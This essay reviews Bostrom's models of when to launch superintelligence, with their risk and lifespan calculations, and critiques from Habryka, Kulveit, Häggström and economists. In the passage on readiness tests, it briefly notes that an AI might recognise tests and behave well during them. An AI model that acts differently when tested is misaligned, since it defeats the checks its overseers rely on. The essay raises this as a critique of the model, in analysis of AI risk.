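Yudkowsky and Soares had written that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replied that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else now alive will die within decades. Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for nothing. Bostrom compared it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient may die in surgery but will probably die within months without it, and a successful operation would bring many more years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon can make sense, but the patient may not live that long.

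In this comparison, Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing. He wrote in the version on his website that it "becomes clear" that people now alive can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the version he posted on LessWrong, he wrote "plausible" instead of "clear". "Plausible" is the better word because the conclusion depends on several numbers that nobody knows.

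Bostrom adopted the person-affecting view for this paper without endorsing it as the whole truth. He considered only "mundane" factors, leaving out topics such as aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds. He treated the launch as a single event, though he noted that an actual launch might be gradual.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model offers only two choices, launching today or never. Bostrom put the average person's remaining life at 40 years, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence gave everyone the health of a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

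(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom added that the tolerable chance of building an AI with the wrong goals might be higher than these limits, because such an AI might not kill everyone.

The model assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires got it. If one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the others gained nothing, the limit would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred did, it would fall to 25%. Even 25% is surprisingly high when 99% of people would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit, which shows that an average is a poor guide to who gains.

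### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows the launch to happen later. Each year, safety research removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk. Until the launch, people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and after a successful launch at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. If the risk starts at p₀, the wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

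If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now. Waiting is better as long as research lowers the risk fast enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime, that is, until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). That level is 69% if research removes 1% of the risk each year, 19% if it removes 10%, and 3% if it removes half. This is the break-even rule from Yudkowsky's quarrel with den Otter, with ordinary deaths in place of nanowar.

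| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

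The best launch date depends most on the starting risk and the speed of safety research, neither of which anyone has measured. Long waits are best when the risk is high and research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If research is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

The death rate matters almost as much, and the model sets it too high at first, which makes a short delay look more harmful than it is. To get an average remaining life of 40 years, the model assumes that 2.5% of people die every year from the start. The actual figure is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, raising the best wait from eight months to 8.6 years takes only a change in the death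 rate from 2.5% to 1%. So the case for launching almost immediately at that level of risk depends largely on the simplified death rate.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then added other features of people's preferences, one at a time. The table below shows their cumulative effect. Its second column gives the results of his formulas for the original choice between now and never.

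| What the model counts | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | now |
| Also a 3% yearly discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also life twice as good after launch | 72% | now | 6.7 years | now |
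| Also diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value, while the next few decades keep much of theirs. The 97% limit, the most quoted number in the paper, then drops to 44%. The higher limit depends on people valuing their 900th year as much as their next one.

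Some readers thought Bostrom had picked 1,400 years to get the result he wanted. He replied that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but that the fuller models would not favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases even if people could live for a billion years. He is right, because at a 3% discount rate, living forever is worth only about 2% more than living for 1,400 years.

If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, people have more to gain, and the best date moves earlier. The effect soon levels off, because once the gain is large enough, the best date is close to the one that maximises people's chance of living to enjoy it. If the improvement in quality of life is very large, discounting even favours an earlier launch, because impatient people do not want to wait for it.

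People are more cautious when each added year of life is worth less to them than the one before. Bostrom observed that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. To allow for this, he raised the value of a life to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Before discounting, a life 35 times as long then counts as 14 times as good. Someone with these preferences would still accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the rest of their life, and it is hard to believe that most people would.

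The last layer is priority for the worst off, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argued that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. Under his formula, if the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a person who expects to live another eight years should want to launch now, while one who expects another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years.

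The young might deserve priority instead, if what matters is reaching about 70 and later years add little. Bostrom called this the "full cup" view and admitted that it would make the best wait significantly longer. He rejected it because old age seems unattractive due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cited a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives. It also counts against his claim that sick people have less to lose, since most of these patients would give up hardly any time to be well, let alone risk losing all of it.

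### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, a superintelligence is ready to launch and safety research removes the same share of the risk every year. A simpler example shows what happens if progress slows. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, and research lowers it by two percentage points in the first year, one in the second and half a point in each year after that. Suppose also that 1% of people die each year.

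| Years waited | Risk at launch | People still alive | Chance of living to see a good launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 18% | 99% | 81.2% |
| 2 | 17% | 98.0% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| 4 | 16% | 96.1% | 80.7% |

Waiting two years is best. Each year of delay lowers a person's chance of seeing a good launch by about 0.8 percentage points, because 1% of people die each year and a little over 80% of them would have benefited. Research raises that chance by more than 0.8 points in each of the first two years, but not in the third.

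Bostrom expected the fast progress to begin once researchers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, and to last until they have solved the easier problems. Having the system lets them examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, instead of studying only weaker systems and theories. In the example, suppose the system is still five years away and research lowers the risk by only half a percentage point a year until then. Each of those years reduces a person's overall chance of seeing a good launch. Waiting through all five and then pausing for two gives a 79.7% chance, while building the system now and pausing for two years gives 81.3%. Bostrom therefore advised developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build the system quickly and then take their time before deploying it.

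In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system already exists, and research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when Bostrom assumed that progress would slow down, so they are only as reliable as his guesses about when that happens.

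In another scenario, the system would normally arrive in ten years, but the decision-maker can speed it up. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. The only drawback of speeding up that the model includes is the loss of safety research that would have taken place during those ten years. A real crash programme might also alarm rivals or leave governments no time to prepare. Goertzel also wanted to learn from real systems, but he wanted to spend years with weak ones first, a stage that Bostrom's plan shortens.

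Bostrom also modeled a version with a readiness test, in which the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. The team runs a test each time its work has removed another fifth of the risk, and a system with a 20% risk fails the test 20% of the time. The average risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test. A pass lowers the team's estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The team launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a date in advance.

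In the scenario where the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some scenarios, testing leads to an earlier launch at a slightly higher risk, because a team that has seen good results can launch sooner. In the model, a dangerous system fails tests more often than a safe one, which would not be true of an AI that recognises tests and behaves well during them. Bostrom also warned that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

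The best length of pause also depends on the death rate. The pause should be shorter if powerful AI short of superintelligence brings new weapons and wars, and longer if medicine improves without superintelligence. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom thought it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. One commenter complained that he had never estimated the likelihood of such a breakthrough, though it would change his conclusions more than almost anything else. Bostrom answered that progress on ageing had been slow, but AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives, which he took as another reason to pause late rather than early. His answer is reasonable, but the commenter was right that the main results don't account for the possibility.

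### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom wrote that his models did not by themselves support any particular policy, and he listed more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Many of them fall into a few groups:

- **Bad timing.** An early pause may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If people call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, later warnings lose credibility.
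- **Displacement.** Work may move to less careful developers, secret programmes or the military. An exemption for national security would make that last shift more likely.
- **Stored-up progress.** If computers and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively once it ends.
- **Enforcement.** Governments may build a system of control that outlasts its purpose, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict.
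- **Permanence.** A short pause may turn into a ban that nobody lifts.

On the last point, he suggested that the officials in charge might always be people who are neither very old nor very ill. They would have a personal interest in waiting, and others would replace them by the time they were old.

One commenter replied that most of the list describes pauses that fail, and so doesn't count against a pause that works. This is true of the items about secret programmes and cheating, but anyone who campaigns for a pause has to account for the chance that it fails. The commenter also argued that a proper pause would stop progress in computers and algorithms, which the treaty proposed by Yudkowsky's institute is meant to do.

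Bostrom found it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he also wrote that current leads are only a few months, while the best pause in his models is often longer than a year. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thought both sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. So the short pause he recommends would probably require the kind of cooperation between governments that he lists among the dangers.

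### Killing 97% of the people

In a footnote, Bostrom allowed p to mean either the chance that the launch kills everyone or the share of humanity it kills. A commenter concluded that if a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable under the simplest model, then certainly killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years must be equally acceptable. Almost everyone would find that horrible. Yet a person who cares even a little about future generations should prefer killing the 97% to the launch, because the survivors could have children.

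Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, never that such a risk was "acceptable". He said the simplest model leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He also thought there might be moral reasons to judge killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were the same.

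The first part of this reply is fair, but the fuller models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. With all the layers in the table above except priority for the worst off, and research removing a tenth of the risk each year, someone who starts with a high risk should launch when it has fallen to about 21%. In those models, launching at that risk is equivalent to killing 21% of people for certain. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die might excuse a bystander who fails to stop an AI project, but it does little to excuse the person who launches the AI, because launching is an act.

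### People who do not exist yet

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the paper's moral view to that of someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others die for it. He argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. He also objected that Bostrom states some conclusions, such as the comparison with surgery, without repeating that they hold only under one moral view.

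Bostrom repeated that he did not endorse the view all things considered. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people centuries from now, whom they often leave with debts. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive is happy. Another commenter took Bostrom's side, citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly.

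Habryka is right that the models' results depend on complete indifference to future people, and even a little concern for them changes the results a great deal. The commenter who found the slip in Bostrom's table reran the basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120. The best wait became at least four years in every case Bostrom had considered.

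### What people want, and who asked them

People now alive may want things that the models do not count. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by younger people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. He thought that people hardly understand the world now and that AI might help them do so. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had put off. But people have this wish today, so leaving it out is a choice about whose preferences count, not just about whether to count future people.

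Other commenters raised outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. In Bostrom's models, a failed launch just kills everyone. If a bad outcome could last 1,400 years and be as bad as a successful launch would be good, each percentage point of its probability would cancel one percentage point of the chance of success.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström was angrier. He admired Bostrom's earlier work but called the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then say he was only following one moral view to its conclusion. Häggström held him responsible for choosing to study that view first, when a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he gets to the other. He also noted that the calculations sometimes recommend an immediate launch even at a 95% risk. The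 basic model does recommend this if safety research makes no progress, but not once people discount the future by 3%.

Häggström thought ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and would not agree to 95% or even 1%. He therefore wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches, and complained that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He was especially worried that Amodei would read the paper and be encouraged to go faster.

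Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly answers this too. He argues that patients make the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that such an analysis can also inform a decision about AI, whoever makes it. He expected the actual decision to be made in ways that were neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't justify the comparison with surgery. A patient can refuse surgery, whereas a person who objects to a launch still has to live or die with the result. Bostrom also acknowledges that the best date for each person depends on their age, health and wealth. A single best date is therefore a compromise between people's interests, and choosing it is a political decision.

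### What risk economists would accept

Economists have asked similar questions about wealth. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom discusses, models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. To see why in a simplified calculation, suppose a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year, and a single gamble on AI could make everyone much richer without lengthening their lives.

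If value grows with the logarithm of consumption, becoming 50 times as rich adds ln 50, or about 3.9, to the original 6, so the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 3.9/9.9, or 39%. For a millionfold increase the limit is 70%, and it approaches 100% as wealth grows. But if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, so that value is 7 − 1/c at c times today's consumption, even infinite wealth adds only 1, and the limit never exceeds 1/7, or 14%.

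Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a cautious conclusion for the same reason. They consider a planner deciding for humankind whether to allow transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to lower the chance of extinction, and might refuse the technology if that chance could not be brought to zero. The hoped-for abundance can outweigh the loss only if value has no upper limit. Even then, the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety, and Growiec and Prettner think the world now spends far too little on it.

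Bostrom's answer looks so different mainly because he counts longer lives as well as richer ones among AI's benefits. Jones, too, found that people could tolerate much more risk if AI also reduced deaths. In the simplified calculation, discounting at 3% and adding Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans raises the limit on tolerable risk from 14% to 52%. An extra decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the one before it, whereas extra goods lose value, as a second car does. In earlier work Jones had argued that societies spend more on staying alive as they grow richer, and that they can even be right to restrain growth for safety. A rich society would have reason to take a large gamble if it expected AI to cure ageing, but not if it expected only more goods.

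*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes another effect that matters to anyone who plans only for their own lifetime. Its model adds each person's risk of dying to the risk that everyone dies, and both make people discount the future. If the combined risk is 2.6% a year, a person can expect to live another 38 years, and cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds about a year and a half. At 5%, the same cut adds only about five months. People who believe that extinction is likely may therefore have less selfish reason to pay to prevent it, because they expect so little future to protect.
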